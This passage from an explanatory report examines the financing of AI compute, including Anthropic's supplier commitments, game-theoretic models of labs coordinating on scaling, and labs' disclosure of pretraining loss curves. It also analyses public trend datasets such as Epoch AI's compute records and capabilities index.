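| Broadcom | about $161 billion | five-year leases of TPU systems | Parekh |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | cloud capacity | Sean |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | use of Nvidia chips through 2029 | Forlini |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | cloud capacity | Sean |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | cloud capacity | Sean |

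Forlini reports that some of the capacity Anthropic has ordered, worth $125 billion to $150 billion, will become available only between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic can't know today which models it will train on those machines, or how. It is betting that more compute will still be worth having then.

A lab's plans can create business for lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a deal in which investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion in debt to pay for TPU systems for Anthropic. The borrower is a separate company set up for the deal, with the equipment as collateral. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the systems arrive, and should have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Broadcom supports the loan up to a fixed maximum, so it takes on part of the risk without borrowing the full purchase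 price. Its exposure grows as equipment arrives and shrinks as Anthropic makes its payments.

Suppliers also invest in the lab directly. According to Amazon's quarterly report, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more. Amazon also offers a credit facility that opens as Amazon reaches milestones for delivering compute, so Anthropic can borrow from the company whose machines it rents. The $8.0 billion is only about 7 percent of the $110.0 billion that Anthropic has promised Amazon, so the arrangement is less circular than it may look, and most of the promised money has to come from elsewhere.

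The cloud companies are spending on a similar scale for themselves and their other customers. Fortune reported in October 2026 (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*) that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That totals up to $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

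With Oracle, these companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. It also overlaps with Anthropic's commitments, so adding the two would count some data centers twice. For example, if Amazon leases a building to serve Anthropic, Amazon's total includes the lease and Anthropic's total includes its payments for that capacity.

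Most people in this chain don't need an opinion about scaling laws. A lender financing TPUs needs to believe that Anthropic will pay or that Broadcom will cover enough of the loss, and a construction company needs to believe that Amazon will pay. Only the labs and their shareholders bet directly on the next model, but a much larger amount of ordinary credit depends on that bet. The collateral also protects lenders less than it seems to, because if Anthropic couldn't pay after a fall in demand for AI, other labs would probably want fewer chips too, and the lenders would have to sell the equipment at a low price.

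Investors then see the results. Anthropic showed some of them its third-quarter revenue before it filed the prospectus, Parekh reports. Quarterly growth had slowed to 45 percent, after revenue more than doubled the quarter before, and some investors began to discuss a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion instead of $2 trillion. They were still willing to invest a great deal. In mid-November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

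In 2020, a lab could show investors a curve of falling loss. Investors can now look directly at economic returns too, though over a much shorter period than the technical ones. Anthropic's prospectus includes a measure called "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by the cost of compute. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that this ratio rose from 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

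### When one lab's investment helps another

A chip factory or a large power connection takes years to build and costs about the same to start whether it will have one customer or five, so suppliers expand only if they expect enough orders. One lab's plans can therefore lower another lab's costs, even though the two compete. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that an investment pays better when others invest too.

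A small game shows when beliefs matter here. Suppose two labs each decide whether to commit to the next scale of training, without knowing what the other will do. Completing the run is worth 14 to a lab. If both labs commit, suppliers expand and the run costs each lab 10. If only one commits, suppliers don't expand and the run costs that lab 16. A lab that stays out gets 0.

| | Lab B commits | Lab B stays out |
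|---|---|---|
| **Lab A commits** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −2, B gets 0 |
| **Lab A stays out** | A gets 0, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both labs commit, neither wants to drop out, because it would give up 4. If neither commits, neither wants to start alone, because it would lose 2. Both outcomes are stable, although both labs prefer the first.

What a lab does depends on p, the probability it gives to the other lab committing. Committing brings 4 with probability p and −2 otherwise, so the lab commits if

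$$4p - 2(1-p) \ge 0, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p \ge \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If two labs each think the other has a 40 percent chance of committing, both will commit and discover that they underestimated each other. At 30 percent, both will stay out, confirming their doubts. The technology and costs are the same in both cases, so each forecast is self-fulfilling.

Now let the value of the run be V instead of 14. The lab commits if

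$$p(V-10) + (1-p)(V-16) \ge 0, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p \ge \frac{16-V}{6}$$

A lab's decision depends on what it expects the other lab to do only when V, the value of the run, is between 10 and 16. Above 16, the run makes money even if the other lab doesn't commit, and below 10 it loses money even at the lower cost. When V is 15, the lab needs to see at least a one-in-six chance that the other will commit, and when V is 11, at least five in six. A lab that considers the chances even commits if V is at least 13.

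### Adding rivalry

Staying out is rarely free when a competitor goes ahead, since the lab with the weaker model may lose customers and researchers. Amodei's remark about customers leaving describes this kind of loss. Suppose a lab that stays out while the other commits loses 3. With the run worth 14 again, the lab commits if

$$4p - 2(1-p) \ge -3p, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p \ge \tfrac{2}{9}$$

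The threshold falls from about 33 percent to about 22 percent. In general, for a run worth V, the threshold is (16 − V)/9. A lab that thinks the chances are even now commits to a run worth as little as 11.5. As the table shows, rivalry also makes some bad investments stable.

| Value of the run | Stable outcomes without the penalty | Stable outcomes with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7 | Neither commits | Neither commits |
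| 7 to 10 | Neither commits | Neither commits, or both commit at a loss |
| 10 to 16 | Neither commits, or both commit at a profit | The same, but with a lower threshold |
| Above 16 | Both commit | Both commit |

Between 10 and 16, scaling is self-fulfilling coordination. Both labs gain if both commit, and each needs only enough confidence that the other will. Above 16, scaling is worth the investment whatever the other lab does. The labs may talk just as confidently about the future and spend just as much, but their beliefs about each other don't affect the result.

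When a run is worth between 7 and 10, scaling is a race. If it is worth 8 and both labs commit, each loses 2. A lab that dropped out alone would lose 3, so neither does, though both would be better off if they stopped together. This race also needs mutual belief to start, because each lab would stay out if it expected the other to stay out. Shared belief can therefore sustain a scaling trend that harms the labs behind it.

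If Altman's third observation is right, scaling falls in the range above 16, at least eventually, because the next model will be very valuable whatever other labs do. Anthropic's filing uses more of the language of a race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its central business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. But a company in any of the three situations could truthfully say so, because even an investment that would be profitable on its own may be more urgent when a competitor is making it too.

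### Do more buyers make compute cheaper?

The game assumes that compute gets cheaper when both labs commit. This is plausible over several years, as suppliers build more factories and spread their costs over more customers, but much less so over several months, when labs compete for a fixed number of chips. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the market for compute "intensely competitive" and warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell their own AI products, could put their own needs first. Shortages can be expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute and went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

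Jason Bloomberg is more pessimistic in *The hidden threat in Anthropic's prospectus* (2026), a guest column for SiliconANGLE. As cloud companies grew, their cost per unit of computing fell because they bought huge numbers of standard servers. Bloomberg argues that AI companies will probably not follow this pattern and that their unit costs may rise as they grow. The prospectus lists 88 risk factors, but according to Bloomberg, rising unit costs are not explicitly among them.

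To model this, we can swap the game's two costs, so that a lab pays 10 if it scales alone and 16 if both labs compete for the same chips. The run is still worth 14. Without a penalty for staying out, a lab commits only if it thinks the chance of the other committing is below two thirds. The two stable outcomes are then those in which only one lab scales. A forecast that everyone will scale would discourage each lab from doing so, as in MacKenzie's counterperformative case.

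With the penalty of 3, however, each lab commits regardless of what it expects its rival to do. Committing gains it 4 instead of 0 if the rival stays out, and loses it 2 instead of 3 if the rival commits. Both labs therefore lose 2, although both would have had 0 if they had stayed out. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the race with falling costs, this one would continue even if each lab came to doubt that the other would scale.

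The real industry probably has some of both. Long-term contracts like Anthropic's give suppliers a reason to expand, which lowers costs later, but in the meantime buyers compete for whatever capacity is available. Labs also know more about each other's plans than the players in the game do, because they announce their data centers, and companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their largest commitments. When a rival has signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a lab can be much more than one-third confident that the rival will try to scale.

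Contracts also make a lab's spending depend less on belief, so data centers can continue to go up even if the original belief fades. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts in the October filing and reports that Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent of that, or $441 billion. If a lab in the game owes 7 of the run's price of 10 whether or not it goes ahead, finishing the run costs only another 3. It will finish any run worth more than 3, even one it would never have started at the full price.

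### Is revenue now paying for it?

Anthropic now has customers who pay for a great deal of compute, so the argument so far may seem out of date. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue reached $11.6 billion and its compute cost $5.6 billion. That is $0.48 of compute for each dollar of revenue, down from $2.51 little over a year earlier. Tully reports that its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of the year. Its net loss of about $80 billion over the same months came mostly from an accounting rule under which a rise in Anthropic's value increased what it owed on convertible notes.

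Anthropic also has many customers besides the companies that supply and finance it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all customers, but 11,900 businesses now spend at a rate of more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. This is strong evidence that labs are selling more than a story about the future. Many customers pay by usage and can leave with little or no notice, so their spending reflects what today's models do for them.

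But revenue did not pay for the scaling that produced those models. A lab that bought compute only out of its earnings would have had $386 million to spend in 2024, before paying its employees. Investors had to be willing to lose money for several years before customers arrived in large numbers. Their confidence was well founded, at least up to 2026, but a lab without such investors would have reached the same scale much later.

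Investors are also still putting in far more money than customers. Financing brought Anthropic $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, about 28 times the cash from its operations. Most of this was unspent at the end of June, when Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The company could therefore pay for its compute out of revenue for now, but it needed investors' money to make its promises for later years credible.

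Anthropic uses most of its compute to develop future models rather than to serve current customers. According to Kahn, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on compute and infrastructure for research and development. Its revenue covered both. A company that expected no further returns from additional compute could have kept much of the research and development money as profit, for as long as its customers were content with its existing models.

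OpenAI is in a weaker position. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, so existing funds or new investors had to cover more than half of its costs. The building boom has also pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in, even though their older businesses make large profits.

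Anthropic's commitments also extend well beyond its current revenue. Its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion amounts to $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion in obligations due over the next twelve months. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the obligations average about $117 billion a year. To keep bringing in about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute, Anthropic would need revenue of around $240 billion a year, about three and a half times its current rate. As of June, customers had committed to only $10.8 billion in future business, about $1 for every $41 that Anthropic can't avoid paying.

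The second-quarter profit also doesn't show whether Anthropic could have scaled without the rest of the industry. Anthropic made $974 million after all expenses, including $5.6 billion for compute, so a rise of about 17 percent in the price of compute would have erased the profit. Its suppliers had already expanded to serve several labs and cloud companies. If a lone buyer would have paid 20 percent more for the same compute, Anthropic's profit that quarter depended on its competitors' confidence as well as its own. But competition for chips may have raised the price, in which case Anthropic would have earned more without those competitors.

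## What labs publish about scaling and what they keep secret

Anthropic's prospectus shows investors what the company owes its suppliers through 2045, but until December 2026 they couldn't see how far the pretraining loss of its models had fallen, which is some of the most direct evidence of how much the compute improves the models. Labs used to publish much more about their training runs, but the largest mostly stopped as training became more expensive and competition grew. Outsiders then had to judge the technical returns from finished models, announcements and rumors.

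### From open papers to closed reports

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the number of training tokens, the total compute and the sources of the text. About 60 percent of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DeepMind was nearly as open in 2022, when it published the constants of its Chinchilla formula. But it didn't release the underlying measurements, so Besiroglu and colleagues had to read them off a chart.

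OpenAI changed course in March 2023, when its GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data makeup, and gave competition and safety as the reasons. The report included a successful forecast of GPT-4's final loss, but the chart showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers could see that the curve had held over several factors of ten without learning how much compute any point represented. Two months later Google withheld the size of its PaLM 2 model but reported that its experiments supported growing parameters and data at about the same rate.

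Other developers kept publishing their fits. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its scaling experiments in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) and gave formulas for the learning rate and batch size. Meta explained in its Llama 3 report how it extrapolated from small runs to its largest model, and some of its researchers worked on Khatri and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, releases the data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights. Anyone can use public sources to learn how to fit a scaling law, but not to find out where the leading closed labs are on their own curves.

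*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though part of the drop may come from new questions and newly added companies. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored highest, with 95, but it isn't competing to train the largest models. Of the companies that are, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored in the middle of the index, and xAI tied for last place with 14.

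### What stays secret

A lab's constants are worth hiding because they depend on its data, so competitors can't replace them with constants another lab has published. DeepSeek fitted the same kind of law on three datasets. The exponent for the best model size was 0.45 on an early version of its own data and 0.58 on a public collection of web pages. With 100 times the compute, a lab using the first exponent would make its model about 8 times larger, while a lab using the second would make it about 14 times larger.

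The data mixture may be an even more valuable secret. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public bodies of text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved the models as much as multiplying compute by 12. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so a lab could get nearly all the benefit of better text with an old recipe.

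These numbers come from public materials and from budgets less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's. Patel and Han think careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost any text. They also argue that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, exceed the hardware's memory, or become too slow to finish. A lab that has solved these problems has an advantage that doesn't appear in any small-scale fit.

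Labs publish least about their failed training runs. In its unusually detailed report on the V3 model, published in December 2024, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million but stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. Readers can therefore work out the cost of repeating the successful run, but not how much DeepSeek spent on the research that led to it.

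### What gets out anyway

When a developer releases a model's weights, it can't keep the model's loss secret, because anyone with enough hardware can measure it on any text. Ivanov did this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* for the base models behind 19 open reasoning models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro only because it didn't fit on the machine. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for its flagship models, because OpenAI doesn't release the pretrained versions. Customers can use the finished models, but later training stages change the probabilities needed to measure loss.

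People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan worked on OpenAI's scaling laws before they helped found Anthropic, so OpenAI's new rival understood the method well from the start.

Outsiders can use chip orders and data center contracts to estimate roughly how much a lab will be able to train, often years ahead, but they depend on the press to learn whether the last run was worth the money. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI hadn't published. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the technology news site The Information wrote that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining.

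### Why disappointments are harder to see

A lab that trains a much better model sells it, so the public soon finds out. If the model is disappointing, the lab can delay it, release it under a more modest name, use it only for internal research or drop it. Outsiders can reasonably treat silence as bad news only if they know a run has finished.

Suppose half of all large runs succeed. A lab announces 90 percent of its successes and 20 percent of its disappointments. If outsiders know that the lab has just finished a run and hear nothing, the chance that it was disappointing is

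$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.89$$

Now suppose they don't know whether the lab finished a run that quarter, and think the chance is one in four. Silence is then what they would expect most of the time anyway:

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.8}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5 \times (0.8 + 0.1)} \approx 0.12$$

Outsiders would have put the chance of a disappointing run at 12.5 percent before the quarter began, so they have learned almost nothing from the lab's silence. A lab that keeps its training schedule secret stops outsiders from concluding from its silence that a run was disappointing.

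People who follow only public news will see a larger share of a lab's successes than of its disappointments, so they will tend to overestimate the returns to scale even if every announcement is accurate. Investors who meet the lab's managers may learn more.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

OpenAI made a rare exception on November 22, 2026, when its chief scientist's post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), included a graph of pretraining loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki wrote that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Pachocki also proposed using loss to set common limits on AI development.

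According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. From GPT-3.5 on, it measured each model's perplexity on internal code that it kept out of training. Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (2026) gives the figure for GPT-4, and The Rupture Brief gives the others.

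| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | about 0.904 | 2.5 |
| Models that began solving open mathematical problems (2026) | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

The losses are much lower than the 1.94 that the Chinchilla formula gave for web text, partly because code is more repetitive and so easier to predict. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, and the losses can be converted into compressed sizes. A program that uses a model's predictions to compress text needs −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. GPT-4's loss corresponds to 1.31 bits per token, and the newer model's loss of 0.76 corresponds to 1.10 bits, so the same code would take about a sixth less space when compressed with the newer model.

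### METR finds a break in early 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replotted the data two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to loss by release date and estimated from the data where the lines met, which was February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the earlier rate and about eight and a half months at the later one.

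METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The multiple is uncertain because the fit estimates a starting level, two slopes and a date from only about a dozen models, and METR left out OpenAI's newest internal model.

The earlier slope also makes progress after GPT-4 look steadier than it was. Loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly as much as METR's first line falls over the whole period to February 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

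The graph plots loss against release date rather than training compute, which limits what anyone can learn from it about scaling. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as rare evidence from a closed lab but wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that, the reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better data or methods. If Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 applied to OpenAI's code, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 by scale alone would take about 37 times the compute. With enough algorithmic progress, it might take no extra compute. An investor deciding whether to pay for the next tenfold increase in compute needs to know which of these is closer to the truth.

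### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Its author was Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that "Labs rarely share this kind of data" and that Anthropic was sharing its own in return. He also argued that loss misses much of what reinforcement learning adds to a model's capability.

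Loss fell over time at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Techkoll reports that METR added Anthropic's data to its analysis and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

If one lab reports a loss of 0.80 and another reports 0.85, we can't conclude that the first has the better model. Each lab tests on its own code, and one codebase may be easier to predict because it has more boilerplate, clearer names or more common programming languages. Loss is also an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, as O'Shei (2026) notes in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*.

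Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 910. If the tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens, the average loss is 0.91 per token. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary might divide the same file into 950 tokens, because it has single tokens for more of the common sequences. A model that used this tokenizer and predicted the file equally well would have an average loss of 0.96. The difference of 0.05 comes entirely from the tokenizer, and it is more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

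A simple solution to this part of the problem is to divide the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Ivanov made this kind of correction for the 19 open models. The labs would also need to test on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent organization could fairly easily build a test set for all the labs. Until one does, the curves can show how each lab's models have changed but not which lab is ahead.

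### Could the break be a measurement error?

OpenAI's curve raises some of the same problems, even though it covers only one company. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, which has about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o switched to one with about 200,000. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If it didn't, and the new tokenizer divides code into fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 looks worse than it should. The graph would then understate the improvement since GPT-4 and make the flat years look flatter than they were. However, a switch in 2024 can't explain why loss started falling quickly in 2026.

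The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. One of his objections is that recent models train on more code, so they might have improved mainly at predicting code and only slightly at predicting other text. If OpenAI greatly increased the share of code in its training data in early 2026, this could produce a break like the one METR found.

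Ivanov's measurements are evidence against this. The texts were newer than anything the open models had trained on, and they covered web pages, code and miscellaneous material. A model that did well on one of these mixtures usually did well on the others, and its loss on code predicted its general test results about as well as its loss on web pages did. But each mixture combined three datasets, and losses on individual datasets didn't always agree as closely. OpenAI's test uses only its own code, so it is more like one of the individual datasets. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) had the same concern when they built Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code so researchers don't have to assume that results on one carry over to the others.

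OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. This affects the exact level of loss more than the comparison between models, because an unusually difficult file makes every model look worse. The comparison would be less reliable if newer models happened to be better at the few programming styles in the sample. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the curve is an artifact but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic's data somewhat support that judgment, since its loss on different code also fell faster in 2026, though the change was less clear.

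### The flat years

If the curve is roughly right, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4's release in 2023 and late 2025. During those years, investors and suppliers greatly increased their spending on AI compute. Unless OpenAI showed them its figures privately, they couldn't see that pretraining loss, the measure behind the original case for scaling, had stalled there.

Investors could have heard that something was wrong. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), an anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. But an investor can't tell from a report that a lab has "struggled" whether its loss has stopped falling or is falling slightly more slowly than planned. Investors also had to weigh such reports against the lab's own announcements, which in those years included a series of clearly better models.

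Test results didn't reveal the stall either. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were improving OpenAI's models while pretraining wasn't, so the capability trend continued. The trend also didn't jump when loss later began to fall quickly. METR found no break in early 2026 in either its own index or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. According to Techkoll, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use a long series of tokens to work on a problem. Gains in the second ability could raise test scores while loss hardly changes.

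Investors were therefore right that models would keep improving, even if some were wrong about the cause. The gains in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from the later training stages, so they were weak evidence that larger pretraining runs were improving OpenAI's models. OpenAI published its curve only after the line had turned sharply downward. Pachocki's stated reason is safety, and the timing alone doesn't cast doubt on that, but the public learned of the stall only once it was over.

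A flat curve doesn't mean that scaling has stopped working, because scale can lower loss only when a lab completes a larger run. gw suggests that OpenAI had trouble training larger models for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. By then OpenAI also had much more hardware than its last successful run had used, so it could scale up several times quickly. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

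GPT-4.5, the exception on OpenAI's own graph, fits this account. Released in February 2025, it was much larger than GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase reads its loss as similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. So loss apparently fell when OpenAI did complete a larger run. Anthropic's loss also kept falling while OpenAI's was flat, which would be surprising if pretraining had stopped working for everyone. Neither company has published the compute behind its points, so better data could account for some of these gains. Still, the evidence suggests that OpenAI had trouble moving along the scaling curve, not that the curve had leveled off.

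If OpenAI was catching up, it is risky to extend METR's faster line, because loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of research and spare hardware. Between GPT-3.5 and the models at 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year, nearly three times METR's earlier rate but well under half the later one. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase predicts that progress will keep accelerating. The losses of the next few models will help show which view is right, provided that OpenAI still publishes them if the curve flattens again.

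## Public datasets of AI trends as shared knowledge

Each lab knows its own loss curve well but knows very little about its rivals' curves. However, everyone in the industry can consult the same few public records of how much compute the leading models took to train and how well they do on tests. The best known come from two nonprofits, Epoch AI and METR. In the two-lab game described earlier, each lab's decision depended on what it expected the other to do, so it matters whether labs and investors see the same trend and know that the others see it too.

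### Why publicity matters

Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full account of this idea in *Convention* (1969). Michael Chwe, in *Rational Ritual* (2001), used it to explain why people gather for ceremonies and why advertisers pay extra for very popular programs. One of his examples is Apple's advertisement for the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. The Macintosh was incompatible with existing computers, so it was a much better purchase if many other people bought one. Viewers learned about the machine and also that millions of others had just heard of it, which they would not have learned from a letter sent to each household.

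In the two-lab game, a run worth 14 benefits the labs only if both commit, and a lab commits if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that the other will. Suppose both labs used to think the run was worth 5, and each now learns privately that it is worth 14. Each thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other has learned this too. A lab that hasn't learned it will stay out, so each lab sees at most a one-in-four chance that the other will commit, which is too low for it to commit itself. Both stay out, although both know the run would benefit them if both committed.

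A chart that each lab reads, and knows the other reads, removes this obstacle. It makes committing reasonable for both labs but doesn't guarantee that they will, because each may still expect the other to hesitate.

### Giving the public number too much weight

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin described a cost of public information in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, each person wants to choose a number close to the truth and also close to what others choose. Everyone sees the same public signal, y, and person i also has a private signal, xᵢ. The best choice is

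$$a_i = w\,y + (1-w)\,x_i, \qquad w = \frac{\tau_y}{\tau_y + (1-r)\,\tau_x}$$

Here τ is the precision of each signal (one divided by the variance of its error), and r is how much people care about matching others, from 0 to just under 1. If r is 0, the formula gives the ordinary best estimate. As r rises, the weight on the public signal rises too, because it is the better guide to what other people will do.

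Suppose labs are deciding how many gigawatts of data centers to plan for. A public chart points to 10, each lab's private evidence points to 4, and the two are equally reliable. A lab that ignores other labs' plans will plan for 7. If r, the weight it puts on matching those plans, is 0.5, it plans for 8, and if r is 0.8, it plans for 9. If the right number is 4, random errors in private evidence roughly cancel across many labs, but the chart's error raises every lab's plan.

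Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that this is rarely a reason to want worse public information. In the same model, making the public signal more precise moves people further from the truth only if they care more about matching others than about being right, and if the public signal is less than one-eighth as precise as the private one, meaning its typical error is more than 2.8 times as large. A lab's private knowledge of its own technical returns could be that much more precise than any public estimate, but its knowledge of other labs' plans probably isn't.

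The true value that people try to estimate in the Morris and Shin model is also fixed, whereas labs help determine how much compute the industry uses. If they all plan for 9 gigawatts and manage to build them, the chart's projection of 10 will look nearly right.

### Epoch AI's record of training compute

Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,000 models and estimates the training compute of many of them. If a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, the researchers can use the 6ND rule. If it discloses its hardware, they can multiply the number of chips by each chip's maximum speed, the length of the training run and the share of that speed the chips reached.

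OpenAI disclosed none of this for GPT-4, but SemiAnalysis reported that training took about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips and 90 to 100 days, at 32 to 36 percent of their maximum speed. An A100 can do up to 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Taking the middle of each range gives

$$25{,}000 \times (3.12\times10^{14}) \times (8.2\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}) \times 0.34 \approx 2.2\times10^{25}$$

Epoch's own entry is about 2.1 × 10²⁵. For some models, Epoch has even less information, so it infers compute by comparing their test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. These entries help count large models, but they can't be evidence that more compute produces better scores, because Epoch already assumes this when it makes the estimates.

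Epoch labels its estimates by how far off they are likely to be. It expects the most reliable to be correct within a factor of 3, the middle group within a factor of 10 and the most speculative within a factor of 30. The trend is so steep, at fivefold growth a year, that an error by a factor of 3 puts a model only about eight months too early or too late on the trend line.

Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch estimated in May 2024 that the training compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch later estimated that compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The small difference between fourfold and fivefold growth compounds quickly. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, and fivefold growth by about 3,100.

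Random errors in single entries mostly cancel in such a trend, but an error that grows over time would bias it. If labs moved more of their compute into the reinforcement learning stage without saying so, and Epoch's estimates missed it, the measured growth rate would be too low.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's second dataset tracks the capability trend. A single test can't cover many years, because early models get almost nothing right and later ones get almost everything right. The index therefore combines dozens of tests, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that

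$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on test } b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty and s how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. If the product in the exponent is 1, it scores 73 percent, and if it is 2, 88 percent. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models connect them. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

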